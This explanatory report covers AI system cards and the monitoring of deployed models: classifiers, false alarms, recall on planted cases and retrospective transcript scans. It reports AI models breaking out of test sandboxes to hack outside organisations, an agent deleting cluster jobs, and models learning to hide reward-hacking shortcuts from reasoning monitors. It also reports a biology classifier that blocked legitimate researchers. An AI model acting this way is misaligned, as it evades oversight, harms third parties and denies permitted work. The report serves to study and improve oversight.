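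As with uplift ratios, the figure of seven doesn't show how common the behaviour is unless the reader knows the starting rate. Whether a headline is too reassuring is also partly a matter of taste. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing an outside tester's unwelcome result that it could have left out. But many people read only the summary of a long card, and if the summary leads them to think safety has improved in every respect, it has misled them, even if every figure further down is correct. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regards the pattern as common to the industry.

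Anthropic disclosed more than either rival about contamination and about how its models compare with other companies'. However, it had stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data that it used to provide, and a ranking of companies would not show that decline.

Simula also criticises a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. This undermines outside testing, because a researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the safeguard suppressed it, and may publish a falsely reassuring score. There may be good reasons to hide the safeguard from users, since an attacker who sees a refusal knows to try again, but outside testers at least need to know when it is active.

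### Late and missing cards

In 2025 developers released some important models without a card. Google opened an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March and published a short card about three weeks later. The fuller report that Reed and colleagues scored is dated 27 June. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card because, it said, the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

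A system card is less useful if it comes out after the model does. In the first weeks after release, people start to rely on the model and others look for ways to abuse it, so a warning published in week six is of little use to the public or outside researchers. Requiring the card on release day also makes the developer finish the tests and write down the conclusions before deciding to release the model.

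California's law now makes a missing report a violation for models above its computing threshold, but it might not have covered every case from 2025. Outsiders usually don't know how much computing power went into a model, so they can't easily dispute a company's view that its model is below the threshold. The law also exempts access that is primarily for developing or evaluating a model. A company could claim that exemption for a preview open to millions of people, though the claim would be hard to justify.

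Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released models in one week of September 2026. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note that most models now come with some mixture of benchmark results, safety tests, cards and technical reports, but they complain that readers can't compare them. Companies often test different things, and even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. As the o3 example shows, a change of format alone can hide nine points of progress.

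How a system card refers to earlier cards has become more important as releases have become more frequent. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the approach to safeguards for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as in two earlier cards. This avoids a lot of repetition, but a reader who wants the full picture has to combine three documents and work out which tests OpenAI ran again and which results it carried over from an older model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives no credit for information that appears only in another document, so that important facts aren't left out of both reports. A short update would be more useful if it listed every earlier result it relies on and marked those that the developer had not repeated.

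### Whether more detail does harm

Some of developers' reasons for leaving things out are good. The most serious is that details can help people who want to misuse a model. An example question from a test on biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a full account of the elicitation may teach others how to get the same help from the model. But most of the eleven items are harmless to disclose, including the number of questions, the version tested and the name of the person who approved the release.

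*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes that developers leave sensitive details out of the card, show them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in the card. A card that does this loses no points. The developer can also black out the dangerous parts of an example question and still show how difficult it is. But a developer that discloses a specific unrepaired weakness in a safeguard invites attacks on it, and may be right to wait until the weakness is fixed.

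Companies also worry that a card could help rivals by revealing a valuable method for getting more out of a model. This is a weak reason to withhold basic facts about a test, because competitors already publish many of them. Reed and colleagues found that each of the three companies disclosed useful details that the other two left out. For instance, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores. Presumably none of the three expected these disclosures to seriously harm its business. Trade secrets are a more plausible reason to withhold training methods, which matter less for checking most safety claims.

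The law largely lets developers decide what to redact. California allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, but the public can't see the redacted text to check. A developer that redacts too much risks little unless the Attorney General asks for the original. A redaction that the company justifies with trade secrets therefore deserves more suspicion than one that an outside body has seen and confirmed to be about weapons.

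The objection that long system cards overwhelm readers comes from experience. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that a card has to include many things in case something goes wrong, even though they look exactly as expected. Mowshowitz tries to skip these, but few people have the time or knowledge to decide what to skip. Simula's complaint about regressions shows that a company can publish a fact and still keep most readers from learning it.

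Each system card could include a two-page summary that lists, in a fixed order, every threshold decision, every safety test on which the model did worse than its predecessor, and every test that the developer dropped, with references to the details. A journalist could then find the bad news in ten minutes, and specialists would still have the other 200 pages. Shortening the cards instead would make the problem worse, because the developer would choose what to cut. Much of the missing information would also take little space to add. STREAM's own sample answers to its criteria often needed only a few sentences, and STREAM offers a three-page template.

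Filling in such a template takes some staff time in the busiest weeks before a release, when mistakes are most likely, but a company that has run its tests properly should already have nearly all of the answers in its records. If a company needs days to find out which version it tested, the delay is useful evidence that its records are poor.

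## How deployed models are monitored

A system card describes a model at the time of its release. Once people are using the model, the developer relies on several layers of monitoring, from automatic checks during a conversation to reports to the police or other developers.

### Classifiers that act during a conversation

The first layer of monitoring is the safeguard classifier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes three common kinds. A developer can ask a general language model whether a text is harmful, which is easy to set up but slow and expensive at scale. It can train a classifier specially for the job, which takes longer, but the classifier can then check an answer while the main model is still writing it. Or it can use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the main model's internal calculations. Probes need little computation and add almost no delay,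 but developers generally have to retrain them for each new model, and they may work poorly on unfamiliar cases.

A classifier that checks each exchange separately misses harm that isn't visible in any single exchange. In April 2026, a China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. At least 25,000 users talked to them within two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the studio's instructions to the model looked like those for an ordinary role-playing product, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

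### Fable 5's biology classifier

A classifier also blocks legitimate work. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its classifier blocked almost all biology questions, and the system passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model that Anthropic calls a "fallback". The company expected this to frustrate biologists, but thought that misuse could be catastrophic and that perfecting the classifier first would delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

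On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. Staff rewrote the rules for what to block, adding detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results to patients and give doctors more help, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers still couldn't use Fable 5 for their work.

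The revision mainly narrowed what Anthropic calls the safety margin, the requests that are very likely harmless but that it blocks anyway. The 85% figure measures only the benefit to users. Suppose the old classifier diverted 100,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one diverts 15,000. Those 15,000 could include all ten harmful requests or none. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but its announcement doesn't give either version's recall, the share of harmful requests it catches. Readers would need recall for both versions, measured on the same set of harmful requests, to judge how much the revision weakened protection, if at all.

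A fallback to a weaker model also offers less protection as that model improves. In one case from the September threat report, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for dual-use virus research in about an hour.

### Account and access checks

The same question can come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme, so developers also check who is asking. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in some countries, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several models with looser biology safeguards.

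The threat report describes two cases in which the classifier interfered little with researchers' work on toxins. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, but these researchers were doing new work that could lead to medicines or poisons. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in such fields, and that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

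Checks on an account holder don't help when somebody else is using the account. One politically motivated hacker worked for a month entirely through stolen keys, the credentials that a company's software uses to access a model. This activity appeared to the developer to come from the keys' owners. Another account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

A developer may also know little about the customers of a legitimate business, even if it knows that the business bought access to its model. Stein and Dunlop (2024) explain in *Safe beyond sale* that cloud hosts, application makers and application users each hold different information about how people use a model.

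### Stored traffic and privacy

Offline monitoring can connect exchanges that look harmless separately, but only if someone has stored them. Many businesses had agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* stated that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep all traffic to its most capable models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, even for customers with these agreements. It already stored consumers' conversations.

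Banks, hospitals and law firms found the rule hard to accept because of their confidentiality duties. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced an alternative on 1 September. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys, while automated systems scan recent traffic and send any alerts to the customer. A public beta had opened by late November. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain no prompts or answers and that nobody at Anthropic can review the conversations.

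This arrangement works well when a criminal has stolen a bank's keys, since the bank wants to know and can act. But if the customer's own managers are misusing the model, the alert goes to the offenders. Customers also have to find staff to handle the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. Anthropic also learns less from its classifiers' mistakes because it doesn't train them on this data.

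Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero data retention until the new system was ready. For those customers, it temporarily gave up the monitoring across requests that it had called necessary in June. Large regulated companies are probably less likely than most to misuse a model deliberately, but thieves also target their access keys.

OpenAI previewed a different approach in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately, and that a new system called Private Safety Processing would look for patterns across interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. So if the customer itself were misusing the model, OpenAI would find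 out, but with little detail.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that OpenAI had not yet published the technical details, so outsiders couldn't check the privacy claim. It also described an exception to zero retention. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review because American law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material.

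More monitoring also brings risks. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats with AI limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. Storing conversations also means that a data breach at the company could expose more data.

### A million false alarms

Harmful exchanges are so rare that even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose people have a billion exchanges with a model, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It flags 95 harmful exchanges and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in ten million.

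If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, reviewing a million flags takes about 83,000 hours. If the billion exchanges that produced them happened in one week, the developer would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers.

Developers therefore need a second automated stage, in which a slower and more careful model rereads each flagged exchange together with the conversation around it. Suppose it passes on 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false alarms:

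| | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | about 1 billion | |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 1,000,000 | 83,000 |
| Still flagged after the second | about 86 | about 10,000 | 840 |

About one flag in 120 is now real, and 21 people could review a week's flags. But the developer has to pay for a million careful checks, and the number of harmful exchanges it misses rises from five to about fourteen. It may also be too optimistic to assume that the second stage passes on only 1% of the first stage's false alarms, because these are the harmless exchanges that look most like harmful ones. If it passed on 10%, reviewers would need about 8,300 hours for a week's flags.

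Grouping flags by account can help more than rereading them. Suppose a million accounts have 1,000 exchanges each, and five of them produce all the harmful exchanges, 20 each. An ordinary account produces one false alarm on average. If false alarms were random, probably no ordinary account would reach ten flags, while each offender would have about 20. In practice, false alarms cluster because some people's normal work, such as a virologist's, repeatedly sets off the classifier. Reviewers would still have far fewer cases to examine. The method requires somebody to store the flags and be able to link them to accounts.

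### Human review, bans and reports

According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report, human reviewers can judge ambiguous cases better than current classifiers, but they work slowly and their access raises privacy concerns. Anthropic lets a small group of approved reviewers open a conversation kept under the 30-day rule only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The reviewers' software prevents them from copying the text and records every access.

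Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. A group of investigators who study the Wagner mercenaries, for example, led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The operator had used Claude daily to produce radio and online news, and this work looked much like a local journalist's.

Once reviewers confirm misuse, the developer usually bans the account, but this often doesn't stop the offender for long. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator was back within days. Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of collecting Claude's answers in more than 151 million exchanges to train its own models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved the traffic to a second group. The number of banned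 accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many offenders a developer has stopped.

Reports to authorities and other companies can reach offenders whom a ban doesn't. They also help because no single developer sees an offender's whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies and with Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

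### What monitoring has found

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The categories include cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation (copying a model's abilities without permission by training another model on its answers). Anthropic says that in each case it stopped the activity, used what it learned to improve its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared information with authorities and other companies.

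Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain this, but Fable 5 seems to have been available for only the last few months of the period, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos.

Much of what monitoring finds is hard to classify. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. Anthropic published five biology cases and did not claim that the scientists involved intended harm.

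OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. Its report of 8 October, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence operation whose accounts OpenAI banned. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. These employees, rather than AI, seem to have written much of what the centre published. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that another Russian campaign had reached relatively small audiences.

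OpenAI also reports distillation. On 30 September, its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The earliest known activity was in the first week of July, so the public heard about the campaign almost three months after it began, though OpenAI may have detected it much sooner.

These reports don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic writes that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. Elsewhere it has called fraud a typical form of abuse, yet scams and fraud take up only four of the report's more than 140 pages.

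### Uplift judged from real offenders

In its cyberattack cases, Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped from the attack's speed, scale and depth, or roughly how fast the offender works, how many targets they attack and how far they get with each. The hacker with the stolen keys, for example, pursued 42 organisations and gained access to at least 14. In another case, criminals took about three hours to turn a single stolen credential into full control of a company's cloud systems. Anthropic thinks that a year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people.

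This evidence has an advantage over any uplift trial because it comes from real offenders, who have their own motives and face real defences. The cases also give some indication of how many people try to cause harm, although the number caught is only a minimum.

But the cases have no control group, so investigators have to guess p₀, the success rate without the model's help, just as experts do when they rate that help. The hacker might have managed nearly as well with another company's model. Anthropic notes that anyone can download attack software that automates much of the same work. If investigators compare this year's attacks with last year's, they may credit Claude with improvements that came from other tools.

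The choice of cases makes the average effect even harder to judge. Suppose a model saves 950 offenders a little time and makes another 50 ten times as productive. A report on the 20 most notable cases would probably draw all of them from those 50. Even if every case were accurate, a reader would greatly overestimate how much the model helps a typical offender. However, the most skilful offenders may never appear in a report because nobody catches them.

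Anthropic also reports cases in which AI helped little. A researcher planning dangerous work on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Anthropic's weakest models, because classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic judged most of the help to be clerical. This is encouraging evidence that the classifiers work, but Anthropic again based its judgement on reading the exchanges, without a comparison group.

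Anthropic rates influence operations on an established six-category scale of how far their content spreads. A French advertising company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most of the articles Anthropic identified got little visible response. The operations that reached the most people used state broadcasters, which already had audiences. In these cases, AI had greatly increased the amount of propaganda but apparently not the number of people who paid attention to it.

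Offenders may also be changing how they use AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described criminals who added AI to their existing methods to work more efficiently. In most of Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases, the model carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. Models improved a great deal in between, but the two companies also chose their cases differently, which may explain some of the difference.

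Anthropic could make these judgements more reliable by choosing a random sample of confirmed cases, including unremarkable ones, and asking outside investigators to estimate how long each operation would have taken without AI. It could also compare an offender's pace before and after losing access to a stronger model. Neither method would be as good as a controlled trial, but both would reduce the bias from choosing striking cases.

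### Agents inside companies

When a company uses agents, an agent may cause harm that the person instructing it didn't intend. Monitors therefore have to examine what the agent does, such as the commands it runs and the systems it contacts, as well as what it writes. Anthropic's new system for businesses is meant to flag agents that go beyond what their users intended, for instance by breaking into an internal database.

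Developers need the same kind of monitoring for their own agents. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had interacted with several government sites in unexpected ways. OpenAI was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and testing. Such a review can uncover past incidents, but developers have to monitor agents while they work to stop an incident in progress.

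Monitors can also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may reveal a plan early. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that models may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that hides their plans.

### What nobody can measure yet

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, is a report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It collects the problems practitioners face, as raised in 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It doesn't estimate how common or serious these problems are.

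Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six kinds: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it follows the rules, and how it affects society. Most of the monitoring that developers describe in their threat reports falls under security. A company can be good at catching hackers and still know little about whether its chatbot makes users dependent on it.

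Practitioners have no trusted standards for monitoring deployed models, and many don't know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Companies have little incentive to share information about incidents, and privacy law sometimes prevents it. Monitoring is expensive, especially for agents that work on long tasks. Workshop participants also said that many organisations don't check whether people who adapt a model are breaking its terms of service.

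Other problems would remain even with more money and cooperation. If a model behaves well only while it detects monitoring, the results can be misleading. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can't see what people do with copies on their own computers or stop them from using those copies.

Rao and colleagues also found a shortage of ground truth, meaning data with a reliably established right answer for each case. Without it, a developer can't calculate its monitors' recall.

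## How to tell whether monitoring works

A developer that lacks ground truth can test its monitors on transcripts it has written itself, in which an AI agent does something harmful, and count how many the monitors catch. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, written by a GovAI fellow in 2026, looked at how companies use such planted cases to test the monitoring of agents they run internally. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be the only companies that have published anything on the subject, and outsiders can't tell from what they published how well either company's monitoring works overall.

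### Five figures to ask for

GovAI recommends that companies report the first three figures below, along with the delay. The false-positive rate isn't on its list, but the other figures are hard to interpret without it.

| Figure | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of traffic that a monitor reads, for each kind of use | A high average can hide a route with no monitoring |
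| Recall on planted cases | Share of planted cases that reach a human reviewer | A figure for the first stage alone leaves out what later filters discard |
| Escalation | Share of the planted cases reaching reviewers that they pass on as serious | On real traffic, a low share may only mean many false alarms |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the monitor flags | A monitor that flags almost nothing scores well |
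| Delay | Time from the harmful act to its detection | Cases that nobody has found yet don't count |

Multiplying the first three rates gives the share of harmful cases the company catches. If monitors read half of what agents do, send 80% of the harmful cases they read to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 90% of those, the company catches 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, though it could truthfully advertise the 90%.

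Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gives the share of internal traffic that monitors read, which ranged from 100% for some agents to 0.2% or less for other uses. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that the cybersecurity incidents behind that month's higher risk rating all happened where the share was 0.2%. At that rate, an agent would have to misbehave about 350 times before the monitor had an even chance of reading at least one of the transcripts. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its best models.

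A company may learn of a problem with an unmonitored agent only from the damage it causes. Anthropic's staff discovered one such agent because it had deleted a large number of other jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

GovAI complains that Anthropic reported its monitors' recall, meaning how often they flag a planted case, but not how often that case survives the later filters and reaches a person. The August report gives some idea of how many cases are lost. According to Mowshowitz, the second stage cuts false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. A similar confusion between part of a system and the whole arose in April. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic corrected it to make clear that testers had attacked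 one key component of a monitoring system, not the full system.

Losing most true positives may still be a sensible trade. If a filter keeps 40% of real cases at random, a model that misbehaves five times has a 92% chance of being caught at least once. But Mowshowitz worries that the losses follow a pattern. If the filter always discards the same kind of case, a model that misbehaves in that way five times is no more likely to be caught than one that does so once. The chance of catching a single act that does great harm is 40% whether or not the losses follow a pattern.

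The filter keeps false alarms from overloading the human reviewers, who at Anthropic read about 50 cases a week. A company that reports 95% recall without a false-positive rate may have measured it at a setting that produces too many false alarms to use in practice.

People also dismiss flags that are correct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that reviewers wrote off some flagged training environments as false positives, which kept flawed ones in use for longer than they should have been. According to a letter to Anthropic from Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, a team at OpenAI noticed unauthorised communication by models in late May but did not escalate its significance. OpenAI did not disclose until 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

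Detection delay is easy to confuse with response time. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had obtained improper access to several models, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Anthropic ended this access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been available for about two of them. The average delay for known incidents will also be too low, because it leaves out undiscovered incidents, which have the longest delays. Planted test cases avoid this problem because the developer knows when it planted each one.

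### Sixty planted cases without a miss

If a developer plants 60 cases and its monitors catch every one, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, by the usual 95% confidence standard. Monitors that miss one case in 20 would catch 60 in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.95 to the 60th power is 0.046. At that miss rate, they would miss about ten of 200 real cases in a year.

For n planted cases and no misses, the highest miss rate m that the test can't rule out is the solution of

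(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

or roughly 3 ÷ n. To get m down to 1%, the developer needs about 300 cases without a miss, and to get it down to 0.1%, about 3,000. A single miss among the 60 raises the limit from about 5% to nearly 8%.

This assumes the cases are independent. A tester who needs 60 may write six scenarios and make ten versions of each. If the monitor recognises either all versions of a scenario or none, the 60 cases count as only six tests, and the limit is about 39%.

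The arithmetic also holds only if planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose half of real cases are blatant and half are subtle, and the monitor catches all of the blatant ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Its true recall is 80%, but a tester who plants only blatant cases will measure 100%. Planting 3,000 of them instead of 60 makes the wrong answer look more certain. This is why GovAI asks companies to make their planted attacks similar to the attacks they fear. GovAI raises the same objection to OpenAI's report that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. If employees notice only obvious misbehaviour, that result doesn't show whether the monitor catches subtle cases.

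Writing realistic cases is difficult because nobody has seen many real ones. Invented transcripts may also share stylistic habits that make them easy to recognise. To reduce this problem, developers could have people who didn't build the monitor write the cases, and base them on real incidents where possible. They should also mix the cases into live traffic without warning reviewers, who will probably look harder if they know they are being tested. A company that reports recall on planted cases should say who wrote them and show a harmless example, so readers can judge how hard the test was.

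### Eleven months without the blocking classifier

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers against biological weapons did not cover any traffic on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. Some 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models, produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but The Next Web quotes Anthropic as admitting that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about.

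The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so anything the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". A count of flags from these platforms would have been zero whether or not contractors had asked anything dangerous. That zero should have seemed odd to anyone who saw it, because some of the contractors were red teamers, whose job was to ask dangerous things.

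Anthropic still had the transcripts. After finding the gap, it had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content:

| Transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams, on the same systems | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Left to explain | 62 |

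Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad purposes.

This is decent evidence against widespread, blatant misuse, because the scan covered all the traffic instead of a sample, but it is weaker evidence against a few careful offenders. Staff can't catch misuse in transcripts that Sonnet 5 failed to flag, so the result depends on the model's recall. Anthropic could estimate that recall by taking the transcripts in which red teamers were known to have asked for dangerous help and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged. The estimate would probably be too high, because red teamers may be blunter than real offenders.

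The 378 red-teaming transcripts are also harder to set aside than the 757 from Anthropic's own staff, because a red teamer with bad intentions would leave much the same record as an honest one. If the 30 transcripts that staff read came from these 378, up to about 34 of the 378 could still be bad even though staff found nothing, by the same reasoning as with planted cases.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it expects an attacker to need repeated help over a long period. Mowshowitz is less sure, because somebody stuck on one problem might need only one good answer. Neither has direct evidence of how attackers would use a model, but the answer affects how reassuring the short conversations are.

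The classifier could have had perfect recall in every test Anthropic ran, and its recall on these 133 million exchanges would still have been zero, so this failure doesn't count against the classifier. A company that publishes only classifier error rates can't reveal such a failure, and may not notice it. Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was open, and now concedes that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has revised the report's rating of the risk posed by known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

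A developer can use its server records to add up all the text its models produce, subtract what the monitors read, and then explain whatever remains. This is a better check than a list of monitored systems, which would not have helped in February because the people who wrote it would have left out the platforms they hadn't thought of. The developer can also send a harmless test request that the classifier is built to block down every route once a week and see whether it is blocked. Anthropic says the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

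### Searching old transcripts

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its records again, this time for misbehaviour by its own models. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests came from an outside partner. The models were told in the test instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

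The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. To save time, the company used an AI agent to find these transcripts, but the agent missed a set that belonged in the search. Staff came across that set in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It included a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026.

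Anthropic then scanned a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, to Claude for review. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The first scan failed because Anthropic overlooked a large set of tests, and the wider scan makes another such oversight much less likely. Finding the four known incidents is only limited evidence of the scan's recall. The formula for planted cases allows a miss rate of up to 53% with four catches out of four, and the staff who designed the scan knew what those incidents looked like. The scan also looked only for harm that leaves signs of internet access, so its first stage could have missed an agent that damaged something inside the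 company.

In the letter of 2 September, Casar complained that Anthropic had not said which period, models and kinds of test the 141,000 runs covered, or whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. These are good questions to ask about any retrospective scan. The fourth incident was in transcripts that this scan left out, so finding three incidents in 141,000 transcripts does not establish the overall rate.

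Casar also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The earliest of the first three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. Anthropic concedes that its monitoring had missed tests, especially those run by outside partners, for which it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an alert within an hour would have left time to stop them, while a weekly review would have come too late to stop any of them.

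The incidents did give Anthropic some realistic test cases. It checked which of its current monitors would have caught the three that it had studied in depth:

- New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably.
- The cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three.
- The classifiers that guard its coding product against dangerous actions would have blocked two.
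- New offline monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the incident with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers the most worrying, because they shared the model's mistaken conclusion that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that last result. The good results are somewhat weaker evidence, because the company built several of these monitors with those incidents in mind. A fairer test would use an incident the monitors' designers had not studied, either the next one or one from another company.

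### When the reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts

Monitors that read a model's reasoning depend on the model continuing to write down what it is doing, which training can discourage. During training, models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, and they often mention these shortcuts in their reasoning. If training also penalises what they write in their reasoning, they may learn to keep using the shortcuts without mentioning them.

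Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon (quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words to do with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took silently rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement and missed these increases.

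If those features are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, the change looks like this for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by a tenth, while those it didn't mention quadrupled. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. This was one small run, and the effect could be larger or smaller in a full-sized model.

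A monitor's recall can therefore fall without any change to the monitor, so a figure measured on last year's model may not hold for this year's. Readers should also ask whether training has put pressure on the model's reasoning, even by accident. Anthropic found that this had happened in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring. Several times, the company had thought it had eliminated nearly all sources of this pressure, and then found more.

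A model's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning also matters. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed.

### Testing the live product from outside

Outsiders can test a company's public products by asking them questions and checking the answers, though they can't plant cases in its internal traffic. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a large test of this kind for the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers from seven AI services to questions voters commonly ask about 63 contested races. The test also found large gaps between answers in English and in Spanish.

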